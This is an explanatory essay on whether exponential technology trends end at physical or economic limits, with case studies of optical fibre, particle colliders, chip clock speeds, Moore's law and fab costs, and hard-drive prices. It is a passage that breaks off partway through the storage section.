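# What ends exponential technology trends: physical limits or economic ones?

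## What counts as a physical limit, and what counts as an economic one?

Many technologies, including computer chips, hard drives, airliners and power stations, have improved by a roughly constant percentage every year for decades and then slowed down. The computing power that companies put into artificial intelligence (AI) is now on the steep part of such a curve. People explain the slowdowns either by physical limits, such as how thin a wire can get, or by economic ones, where the next step was possible but nobody able to pay for it thought it worth the price. Reed (2011), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a short essay on supercomputing, writes that what stops an advance is "usually some physical or economic limit". Forecasters need to know which kind they are facing, because more money can move only an economic limit.

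Progress in optical fibre, the glass thread that carries internet traffic, stalled for almost purely physical reasons. In 1970 the American company Corning made the first fibre that lost less than 20 decibels of light per kilometre, which means more than 1 percent of the light remained after one kilometre. By 1985 the best fibre lost 0.154 decibels per kilometre, or about 3.5 percent of the light. Progress then nearly stopped, and the 2024 record was 0.1396, according to *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues). The cause is Rayleigh scattering, in which tiny variations in density, frozen into the glass as it cools, deflect some of the light. Engineers had already removed nearly every other source of loss. *Hollow core optical fibres with comparable attenuation to silica fibres* (Sakr, Chen and colleagues,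 2020) notes that 35 years of heavy research spending around the world had reduced the loss by only another 0.015 decibels.

Particle colliders, the machines that smash protons or electrons together, ran into an economic limit. Until about 1990, physicists raised the energy of the collisions almost a hundredfold every 25 years. *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* (Tigner, 2001) considered whether a technical limit explained the slowdown since then and found none nearby. Electrical power would eventually constrain proton machines, but not below hundreds of TeV (trillions of electronvolts), and the strongest machine then in existence accelerated protons to one TeV. In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after spending more than $2 billion on it, because the estimated cost had climbed from around $4 billion to nearly $11 billion. *Looking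 Back* (1993), a post-mortem from the American Institute of Physics, lists other grievances too, including bad bookkeeping and a general urge to cut the deficit. Hardly anyone attacked the science. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the campaign against the project in the House, called it good science but "not affordable science."

### Exponential trends and what drives them

An exponential trend is growth by a constant factor per period, which gives the quantity a fixed doubling time. Something that grows 26 percent a year doubles every three years, so after thirty years it has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times its starting value. Such a trend ends when the doubling time lengthens for good, even if the quantity keeps growing slowly. Glass fibre, for example, kept improving after 1985, but by less than a tenth in four decades.

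How a trend ends depends a good deal on what it measures. A record trend, such as the air speed record, follows the best value anyone has achieved, whatever it cost. A single rich sponsor can keep a record trend going, and the trend can end if that sponsor loses interest. A price-performance trend follows how much of a technology's output one dollar buys, such as transistors per dollar. It needs a large market, because manufacturers have to recover the cost of each improvement from many customers, and it can continue for years after people stop setting new records.

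A spending-driven trend grows mainly because spending rises each year, and only partly because each dollar buys more. Suppose a budget grows by 50% a year, and each dollar buys 33% more output every year. Output then doubles annually (1.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2). If the budget stops growing, output growth immediately drops to 33% a year, a doubling time of about 2.4 years, even though the technology is improving as fast as before.

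Real trends can be hard to classify. By Tigner's figures, the top energy of proton machines rose almost 2,000-fold over the 40 years before 2001, while inflation was about tenfold. In constant dollars, the cost per unit of energy fell about 100-fold and the price of a new machine rose about 20-fold, so better engineering contributed more to the trend than bigger budgets did. Without the inflation adjustment, spending looks like the main driver, because the cost per unit of energy fell only tenfold and the price of a new machine rose about 200-fold. On either accounting, spending per machine had to keep growing.

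Spending on a technology cannot exceed the size of the economy. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore calculated that chip sales came to about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986. On the same growth path, they would reach 1 percent around 2005 and 10 percent around 2025, and by mid-century they would equal the entire world economy.

### Kinds of limit

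A physical limit is a bound set by the laws of nature, which no amount of spending can move. An economic limit is the point at which a further step is possible but nobody able to pay for it finds it worth the cost. Moore expected chips to reach an economic limit. He thought "financial realities" would come to control the pace, because costs were rising exponentially and revenues could not do so for long. Many trends end through a combination of the two, when an approaching physical limit makes each step more expensive until buyers refuse to pay.

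Three other things can flatten a trend and be mistaken for one of these limits. One is demand saturation, when buyers no longer value further improvement enough to pay for it, even if the next step has not become especially expensive. *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, a 2014 essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses a simple example to show how the incentive to cut costs depends on what buyers will pay. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and 30 people will pay $100 for it. Halving the production cost adds $150 to a profit of $2,700, which is hardly worth the research. If instead 300 people will pay $10 each, the same cost cut raises profit from zero to $1,500. People who will pay only $1 add nothing to the incentive, because even the new cost of $5 is more than they would pay. Continued price declines therefore need a new group of customers at each stage, and can stall when one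 is missing.

A supply lag is a temporary ceiling that lasts as long as it takes to build factories, machines or power plants. For example, Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that computing cannot keep doubling its power consumption every year, because power plants take time to build. A policy limit is a ceiling set by law or agreement, which a government can lift quickly. The vote against the Super Collider was not a policy limit, because Congress was acting as a customer that declined to buy.

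Physical and economic limits are hard to tell apart in practice, because a physical limit usually turns up first as a rising cost. Even with optical fibre, manufacturers have to draw the fibre slowly and in small volumes to get close to the scattering limit, and they sell it mostly for undersea cables. The ordinary fibre that makes up most of the market scatters about 30 percent more light, as Sakr and colleagues point out. So the record stopped at a physical limit, but most buyers use fibre that falls short of it because of price. Hutcheson writes in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, "Technical barriers are ultimately expressed economically." A company that drops a project will report that it cost too much, and that will be true whether the cause was a law of nature or an incompetent supplier.

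The opposite mistake is to treat an engineering obstacle as a law of nature. A standard formula for the blurring of light implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print features much finer than 69 nanometres. Markov recounts that chipmakers still used that light for several generations of much finer chips, partly by distorting the stencils so that the blurred image came out right. Similarly, Petrovich and colleagues built a fibre that guides light through a hollow, air-filled core and loses only 0.091 decibels per kilometre, about a third less than the best solid glass. The limit set by Rayleigh scattering is real, but it applies to solid glass rather than to all fibre, so anyone who claims a physical limit has to say what it applies to.

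### S-curves and experience curves

Replacements of this kind also explain how a trend can outlive the technologies inside it. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in electronics as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. An S-curve is growth that looks exponential at first and then flattens toward a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

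y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the level of performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t0 is the moment when performance reaches half the ceiling. The same curve follows from a rule about speed, in which y grows at the rate

k × (1 − y/L) × y

While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/k. As y approaches L, the bracket and the growth rate both fall toward zero.

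The ceiling has almost no effect on the early data. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90 percent of its initial rate, and ordinary noise can hide the difference. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021; "sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve) shows that if a curve does not slow at all until it reaches half its ceiling, even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. The paper also reports that fits to unfinished curves tend to place the bend close to the present. Its stock example is forecasts of world oil production. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that production would peak between 1985 and 2000, others have announced an imminent peak ever since, and production has kept rising.

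There is a similar dispute about AI. *Position*, a 2026 paper, fits an S-curve to measurements of AI capability from the research organisation METR and concludes that the bend has already passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replied to this kind of argument in May 2026. Its main example of a bend called too early is an S-curve that a team from the Wharton business school fitted to METR's data shortly before the next model came out. The fit alone was not strong evidence, because early data reveal little about a ceiling. Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause, since L, the curve's ceiling, could represent a law of nature, a saturated market or an exhausted budget.

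An experience curve has no ceiling, and no clock either. It relates cost to the total number of units ever made. The American engineer Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output, and the regularity now goes by the name of Wright's law. In the notation of *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) the relation is

c = c0 × (z / z0)^(−α)

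where c is the cost of a unit once producers have made z units in total, c0 is the cost when the total was z0, and α measures how fast the industry learns. Each doubling cuts the cost by the share 1 − 2^(−α), the learning rate. With α = 0.32 that is about 20 percent, so a $100 product falls to $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

If cumulative output grows exponentially, Wright's law predicts that cost also falls exponentially over time, which makes the law hard to distinguish from a plain exponential trend. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Wright's law forecast best, with the plain exponential not far behind. These results don't establish causation. *How well do experience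 curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) cautions that falling costs may be driving output, since a cheaper product sells more.

The two rules give different predictions when output stops growing. If factories make a steady million units a year, cumulative output goes from one million to two million in one year, to four million after two more years, and to eight million after another four. Each doubling still cuts the cost by 20 percent, but takes twice as long as the last. Plotted against time, the price trend bends just as it would near a physical limit, but the cause is that the market has stopped growing.

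### Three tests

A bend in a chart could thus have nearly any cause, so telling the causes apart takes evidence from outside the curve. The answers to three questions provide most of that evidence.

1. Did a demonstrated machine or prototype exceed the level at which the trend stopped? If so, no law of nature set that level. If not, the matter stays open, because perhaps nobody tried.
2. How steeply was the cost of the next step rising? The telling figure is the ratio between the cost of one step and the cost of the step before. A steady ratio is business as usual, while a sudden jump suggests an obstacle, often a physical limit coming near.
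3. Did buyers want the next step at that price? This has to include what they would have paid at a lower price, or an economic limit will look the same as demand saturation.

An invented example shows how the answers combine. A company makes magnets for hospital scanners and doubles their strength every three years, then stops at 16 units. The alloy in the magnets breaks apart at 40 units in any design.

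| Magnet strength (units) | Cost of developing it ($ million) | Ratio to previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | – |
| 4 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 36 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 32 (never sold) | 400 (estimate) | 7.4 |

The company's laboratory once ran a 32-unit prototype for an hour, so physics did not set the stopping point at 16. At the old ratio, the next step would have cost $81 million, but bracing an alloy that was close to breaking added $319 million. Hospitals valued the stronger magnet at $150 million in all, so they would have paid $81 million but not $400 million. The ending was mixed because buyers refused the price, but the alloy's physical limits had made that price nearly five times as high. The alloy's ceiling of 40 is only 1.3 doublings above 16, or four years at the old pace, so cost ended the trend about four years before physics would have.

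Changing one or two details of this example would change the kind of limit. If the alloy broke at 17 units, the limit would be physical, and no prototype at 32 could exist. If the next step cost $81 million and hospitals wanted it as much as ever but could raise only $70 million, the limit would be purely economic. If they offered $5 million because their scans were already sharp enough, the cause would be demand saturation. If they offered $500 million but had to wait four years for a new winding machine, it would be a supply lag. If a safety regulation capped magnets at 16 units, it would be a policy limit. In all of these cases, the chart of magnet strength would look the same up to the year the company stopped.

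## Why did chips stop getting faster, and did factory costs then slow Moore's law?

Computer chips went through two slowdowns about eight years apart, though transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up chips, kept shrinking throughout. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising exponentially around 2004. The cost of a transistor fell fast until about 2012, and engineers and economists still disagree about how much it has fallen since.

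### The end of rising clock speeds

The IBM PC of 1981 ran at about 5 megahertz, or five million steps a second. By 2000 processors ran at about 2 gigahertz (GHz, billions of steps a second), 400 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled every 2.2 years. In October 2004 Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.6 GHz, and Intel had just dropped plans for a 4 GHz version, according to Silicon Semiconductor (2004). Twenty years later, the chip Intel advertised as the fastest desktop processor on sale reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. If clock speed had kept doubling every 2.2 years, it would have reached nearly 2,000 GHz.

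For a long time the extra speed had cost little in power, for a reason that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Every time a transistor switches, it fills or empties a small store of charge. The power this takes is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose a new generation of manufacturing shrinks every dimension by 30 percent, and engineers lower the voltage by 30 percent as well. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, because the charged surfaces have half the area but sit closer together. V² falls to 0.49. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Multiplying the three gives

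0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.49

While Dennard scaling lasted, halving a transistor's area also halved the power it drew, even though it ran 43 percent faster. Twice as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, so the heat per square millimetre did not change, and a chipmaker could sell a faster chip with the same fan.

Nearly all the benefit depends on lowering the voltage. At a fixed voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1, so each transistor draws as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Even if engineers keep the clock speed constant, it rises by about 40 percent.

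Leakage is what stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still gets through, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier anyway. This leakage current follows

I ∝ e^(−Vt / (n × kT/q))

where Vt is the threshold voltage, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, q is the charge of an electron, and n is a number slightly above 1 that depends on the design. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper, reckoned that 160 millivolts of threshold make a 100-fold difference to leakage. Chipmakers could afford to lower the threshold while leakage was negligible, but by the early 2000s it had become a large item. In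 the most efficient designs it came to about 30 percent of the power that the chip spent on switching.

Engineers also could not leave the threshold voltage alone and keep lowering the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Supply voltages had roughly tracked transistor size since the mid-1990s, but they barely fell from the 130-nanometre (nm) generation onward, which Intel first shipped in 2002. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor at about 1 volt and adds that the insulating layer under the gate leaks badly once it is fewer than seven atoms thick. Chipmakers got around the leakage in 2007 by switching to a different insulator, such as hafnium oxide, but this did not restore the old fall in voltage.

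Chips in 2004 also ran much hotter than Dennard's rules implied. Horowitz and colleagues found that heat per unit of area had risen about 30-fold over roughly two decades, when in theory it should have stayed level. Shrinking alone would have raised the clock speed 1.4-fold with each generation, but designers had been doubling it by splitting the work into smaller steps and tuning the circuits. So when the voltage stopped falling, chips were already producing most of the heat a cheap fan could carry away.

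Chips can run faster than 4 GHz, so physics did not set the trend's stopping point there. CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* mentions hobbyists who were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz and a company that sold a machine sped up to 4 GHz. In 2012, IBM sold a mainframe processor that ran at 5.5 GHz with advanced cooling. The highest speed measured on a commercial processor is 9.206 GHz, which a Chinese hobbyist reached with liquid helium, as reported by Hofer (2026) in *9206 MHz*. Deep cold removes heat faster and reduces leakage.

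These records are weaker evidence than they look. According to heise online's *Record clock speed*, only one core had to reach the speed, and only briefly, and record-setters pick their chip from dozens or even hundreds. The record has also risen slowly, from 6 GHz in 2004 to 9.2 GHz in 2026, or about 2 percent a year, even though cost hardly matters in these contests. A well-funded sponsor could have had a somewhat faster processor, but probably not one that kept up with the old trend.

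A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, so power grows roughly with the cube of the speed. Raising the speed from 3.6 to 4 GHz, an 11 percent gain, would have produced about 37 percent more heat. Dean McCarron of the research firm Mercury Research thought Intel could technically have released the 4 GHz chip. But testing it to work in all conditions would have cost far more than it brought in, and he expected only a few thousand to sell.

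Buyers still wanted faster computers, and Intel had a more efficient way to supply them. By the cube rule, a processor core (a complete calculating unit) running at 80 percent of full speed draws about half the power, so two such cores do 1.6 times the work of one full-speed core on about the same power. The Register (2004) reported that Intel thought its staff were better employed on dual-core chips, but that customers should still expect 4 GHz in about 2006, a date Intel also missed. Clock speeds therefore stalled for both physical and economic reasons. A constant of nature made each extra gigahertz produce more heat, and chipmakers and their customers switched to multi-core chips well before anyone reached the fastest speed possible.

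Adding cores sped up programs less than raising the clock speed had, because a program gains from extra cores only if its work can run in parallel. Amdahl's law, from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from n cores as 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n), where s is the share of the work that has to run in sequence. If s is a tenth, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests of everyday programs rose 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 but only 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, so the doubling time went from a year and a half to more than four years. The heat problem also returned, because packing in more transistors at a fixed voltage heats the chip even when the clock speed stays the same. Researchers projected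 that by 2018 as much as half of a chip's cores would have to stay switched off at any moment, which they called "dark silicon".

### What Moore's law measured

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. This is narrower than the usual version of Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. A package costs about the same whether the chip inside holds ten components or a hundred, so adding components lowers the packaging cost of each one. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, goes down.

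A hypothetical example shows why the cost per component has a minimum. Suppose every chip costs $10 to make and package. With 50 components and a yield of 80 percent, each working component costs 25 cents. With 100 components and a yield of 60 percent, it costs about 17 cents. With 200 components, the yield drops to 20 percent and the cost rises back to 25 cents. The cost per component is therefore lowest at about 100 components, and better manufacturing raises that number.

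In 1965 Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, and he expected that number to double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. His law was therefore a price-performance trend from the start, tracking the most economical number of components per chip rather than the most that could fit. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through just five points.

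Moore predicted the trend's first slowdown, which came within ten years. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, which mostly meant using up wasted space between components. The newest memory design had almost no wasted space left, so this source of growth had reached a geometric limit, while the other two continued. Moore therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by about 1980, but the change came immediately.

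Since then the cost of a transistor has depended mainly on two quantities, which Flamm multiplies together:

cost per transistor = cost of processing each mm² of silicon × mm² of silicon per transistor

A new manufacturing generation, or node, traditionally shrank the smallest features by 30 percent, which halved the silicon area per transistor. Because processing costs per square millimetre stayed nearly flat over long periods, a new node every three years cut the cost of a transistor by about 21 percent a year. In the mid-1990s the industry sped up to a node every two years, which by the same arithmetic cut the cost by almost 30 percent a year.

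### Dearer factories

Chip factories, or fabs, got more expensive the whole time. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. For a long time this could not end Moore's law, because the number of transistors on each wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which chips are made, grew faster than fab costs. If a fab's price doubles in four years, and two new nodes in that time quadruple the number of transistors per wafer, the factory cost per transistor halves. It rises only when the transistor count per wafer takes longer than four years to double. Chip History Center's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) reached the same conclusion by converting the price of a fab into a cost per wafer, per square centimetre and per transistor.

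In his 1995 speech, Moore said that a typical machine for the factory cost about $12,000 when he and his partners founded Intel in 1968, and that he expected the figure to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines handled no more wafers per hour, but each wafer had sixteen times the area. Machine cost per unit of silicon had therefore risen about 60-fold, while finer lines had packed several thousand times as many components onto the same silicon over 35 years. Larger wafers were important because each move to a bigger size brought the processing cost per square millimetre back down. The last such move, to 300 millimetres, came around 2002. Intel's planners expected the next, to 450 millimetres, at the 22 nm node, but Intel shipped that node in 2012 on 300-millimetre wafers and the move to 450 never happened.

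Fab prices have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts, which is a doubling every four years. Moore put the cost of plants under construction in 1995 at just over $2 billion, so the law would predict about $256 billion by 2023. GlobalFoundries spent $6 billion on the plant it opened in New York State in the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* gives $20 to $30 billion for fabs at the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes, and about $200 million for each machine that prints patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. These plants differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the price seems to have doubled about every eight years since 1995.

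Even so, $20 billion is a lot for one company to recover. Moore's plant handled 5,000 wafers a week, or 1.3 million over five years. Spread over that many wafers, a $2 billion plant costs about $1,500 per wafer and a $20 billion plant about $15,000. A company with only enough orders to fill half the plant pays twice as much per wafer for it as a rival that can fill all of it, and eventually stops building such plants.

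Companies have left the business at each stage. In computer memory, Flamm reports that Samsung, Hynix and Micron had between 80 and 90 percent of world sales by 2011. Europe's last producer had filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and all the Japanese makers and most of the Taiwanese ones had left the market by the time Flamm wrote. In processors, GlobalFoundries skipped the 10 nm node to go straight to 7 nm, then abandoned 7 nm in 2018. That left Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

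### Did transistors stop getting cheaper after 28 nm?

The best public figures on manufacturing cost come from Intel, which showed them to investors in 2015 with every quantity set to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm read the values off Intel's chart. The last column gives each node's processing cost divided by the previous node's.

| Node (nm) | First shipped | Processing cost per mm² | Silicon per transistor | Cost per transistor | Ratio of processing cost to previous node |
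|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 90 | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| 65 | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| 45 | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| 22 | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 14 | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.29 |

Processing costs had been rising about 15 percent with each node, and then they jumped 29 percent. On Intel's figures, the cost per transistor kept falling anyway, because the area of silicon per transistor shrank even faster. Flamm is a little suspicious of these figures. The area per transistor falls by the same 38 percent at every node down to 22 nm, and real factory data are rarely that regular, so Intel may have plotted a trend line rather than measurements. The figures probably also leave out research and development costs.

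Other companies disagreed. From about 2012, chip designers that pay a manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their products complained that transistors cost at least as much at 20 or 22 nm as at 28 nm. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all said so in public. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years. A Samsung manager said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Charts showing the cost per transistor falling until 28 nm and then rising became common in industry talks.

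Many of those charts seem to come from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which had calculated the costs with a model. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced all of them to that report in a lecture described in *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016). Foundries publish no price lists, so hardly anyone outside could check the model. Yeric estimated that the cost per transistor was still falling for a chip that sells 100 million copies but had nearly flattened out for one that sells 300,000.

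Design costs account for much of that difference. Flamm cites estimates from the research firm Gartner that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm, $170 million at 28 nm and $270 million at 14 nm. Spread over 100 million chips, $270 million comes to $2.70 each, but over 300,000 chips it comes to $900 each. Flamm suspects that the pessimistic charts include such one-off costs and that the foundries' own figures do not. If so, the charts could be right for customers who order few chips, and the foundries' figures for those who order many.

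The evidence since then favours the pessimists, at least about the slowdown. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that the cost of 100 million transistors had stayed flat or risen since TSMC began mass production at 28 nm in 2012. Price data, which do not depend on the IBS model, also suggest a slowdown. In US government statistics, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s and 3 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. Memory prices in Korea, which makes most of the world's memory chips, fell by a quarter to a third a year between 2005 and 2011, then hardly fell for five years. One study found that quality-adjusted prices for Intel's processors kept falling at the old rate, but Flamm concludes that it probably left out characteristics of the chips that affect their price.

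New nodes also came more slowly. Intel moved to a new node every two years until 14 nm in 2014, but the next took about five years.

Manufacturers went on from 28 nm to make 14, 7, 5 and 3 nm chips in large volumes, so 28 nm was not a physical limit. But the cost of each new generation rose faster than before, in good part because the wavelength of the light in use was too long for the new patterns. Fabs had to print a single layer in several passes, which took more machine time. Some customers refused the higher price and stayed at 28 nm. Physical and economic causes together therefore ended the fast decline in cost per transistor around 2012, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing at a slower pace.

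### Predictions that economics would come first

Most early writing about the limits of chips concerned physics. The electrical engineer James Meindl, for example, arranged the limits in a hierarchy from thermodynamics up to the design of whole systems. Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, argued that economic limits would slow the industry before physical ones did. Just as gains from clever design had run out in 1975, they wrote, the industry might soon reach the end of its "economically unlimited growth". Transistor counts would then grow more slowly, so chips would take longer to reach the physical barrier.

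Robert Colwell, who ran the chip technology office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made a sharper version of the argument at a Stanford conference in 2013. Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* carried his explanation. A company like Intel spends billions on a new node because it expects to earn back more. If it comes to doubt the profits, or just the technology, it may not invest. The makers of the specialised tools would then lose a main customer and stop investing too, and without new tools no other chipmaker could continue the trend. On this account, the trend could end abruptly even if every company acted sensibly. Colwell thought the industry had to succeed "at the physics AND the economics", and that engineers, after beating so many physical obstacles, paid too little attention to the economics.

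For planning purposes he treated 7 nm, in 2020, as the last node, though he thought the industry might struggle on to 5 nm in 2022. Chipmakers have since reached 3 nm. There had been many similar forecasts before his. In 1995 Moore recalled that some people, apparently including himself, had expected ordinary optics to fail at one micron (1,000 nm), and he said he could see no way for ordinary optics to go beyond 0.18 microns (180 nm). Intel was shipping 14 nm chips less than 20 years later. In 1999 the industry's shared technology roadmap warned of a "red brick wall" at about 100 nm that could block further shrinking by 2005.

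Yeric thought such forecasts tend to fail because people judge a new node by its early results. The first wafers have many defects and the machines run slowly, but both improve a lot once volume grows. The 1999 warning was wrong even though one of the problems behind it, leaking insulators, arrived roughly on time. Engineers replaced the insulator and shrinking continued, while the closely related leakage below the threshold ended the rise in clock speeds. Forecasts of a slowdown have a better record than forecasts of an end. Moore was right about the change of pace in 1975, and the industry did lose its steady cost declines a couple of years after Rupp and Selberherr wrote.

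Keeping the pace also took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They divided total research spending at some thirty chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers. This gave a number of "effective researchers" that also reflects money spent on research equipment. Density kept doubling at roughly the same rate while this number rose, so output per researcher fell by 6.8 percent a year. Even with their most cautious way of counting the spending, output per researcher fell eightfold.

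Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense over the period, and that it is not obvious why another doubling from there should take the same effort as the doublings at the start. That is a fair point about how to describe research, but it matters less for what ends a trend, because somebody has to pay the researchers in either case. The 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is perhaps less worrying than it sounds, because it is a doubling roughly every ten years, and the industry's sales grew faster than that for most of the period. Trouble starts when research costs grow faster than sales, and whether that happens depends on finding new customers.

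### Who pays for the next node

Moore partly credited his industry's progress to "a fantastically elastic market", in which people kept finding new uses for cheaper chips. After the 28 nm node, chips were no longer getting much cheaper, so new nodes had to sell on fitting more transistors in the same space and using less energy per calculation, which some buyers value much more than others do.

People in the industry often argue that companies running AI models now pay for nodes that buyers of phones and PCs would not have funded. AI chips are so expensive that the cost of the silicon hardly matters to these companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 60 AI chips that sell for $25,000 each. The silicon in each chip costs about $330. If wafers at the next node cost 50 percent more, each AI chip costs an extra $170, less than one percent of its price. The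 same wafer might yield 500 phone processors, each containing $40 of silicon. The next node would add $20 to the cost of each processor, which is 40 percent of the profit on a phone that earns its maker $50.

Energy use also matters more to AI buyers. An AI data center often has a fixed supply of electricity, so chips that use 25 percent less energy per calculation let it do a third more calculations. AI calculations also divide easily among thousands of small cores, so AI buyers lose little from the end of rising clock speeds, while PC users with older software lose a lot.

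The record of the past decade supports only part of this argument. Nvidia stayed at 28 nm for five years when most of its customers were gamers, and it is now the largest seller of AI chips. But phone sales paid for several of the nodes after 28 nm. Apple was an early large customer for TSMC's 10 nm process, and its phone processors were also among the first chips made at 5 and 3 nm. Phone buyers evidently accepted transistors that were no cheaper because they got a faster phone or longer battery life. AI chips mostly moved to those nodes later, after phone sales had paid for the difficult early years. So AI spending probably matters most for the nodes after 3 nm, where fabs and designs cost even more and many phone owners may not notice the improvement.

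If that is right, the investment chain that worried Colwell now depends on fewer customers. A chipmaker that builds a $30 billion fab for AI buyers needs them to keep ordering for years. If those buyers cut their budgets, a toolmaker could lose its reason to develop the next machine, even though the next node would be no harder physically.

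## Why did hard-drive storage stop getting cheaper at its old pace?

Disk space stopped getting rapidly cheaper at about the same time as transistors did. In 1996 a gigabyte cost about $179, according to the price series in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016). By 2010 it cost 10 cents, a fall of about 41 percent a year. Over the next decade the price fell 15 percent a year, and from 2020 to 2025 it fell only about 4 percent a year.

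### How a drive stores a bit

A hard drive contains spinning disks, or platters, with a thin magnetic film on each side. The film is made of tiny magnetic grains that can each point one of two ways. A small electromagnet called the write head writes a bit by turning the grains in a patch of film to point the same way, and a sensor beside it reads the direction back. Areal density is the number of bits that fit on a square inch of platter.

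The first hard drive, which IBM sold in 1956, held 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2005 density had reached 100 billion bits per square inch, and Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the trend after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. People use the name for several growth rates. StorageNewsletter reports that density grew by an average of 41 percent a year from 1956 to 2014, which is a doubling every two years and matches Moore's law. From 1990 to 2005 it grew about 1,000-fold, or nearly 60 percent a year, and Frey and Sun's *Magnetic nanoparticle information storage applications* mentions rates of 100 percent a year during the 1990s.

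Other writers apply Kryder's law to the price of storage. The engineer David Rosenthal, who studies the cost of digital archives, conceded in *Bits per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012) that he had been treating density and price as one trend. Density and price are related, because a denser platter holds more and costs about the same to make, but they can change at different rates.

Robert Fontana and Gary Decad of IBM compiled yearly industry figures from public sources, and their colleagues have continued the series. The numbers below come from Lauhoff and Decad (2024), *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends*, and Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), *Data Storage Trends*. Density refers to the best drive on sale. Price is industry revenue divided by total capacity sold, and the 2025 revenue is an estimate from price times capacity.

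| Year | Density (gigabits per square inch) | Disk price ($ per terabyte) | Drives sold (millions) | Disk revenue ($ billion) | Flash price ($ per terabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 380 | 272 | 540 | 34 | 3,333 |
| 2010 | 635 | 100 | 652 | 33 | 1,770 |
| 2012 | 750 | 100 | 577 | 37.5 | 780 |
| 2016 | 1,100 | 39 | 425 | 27 | 320 |
| 2020 | 1,300 | 19 | 268 | 22 | 129 |
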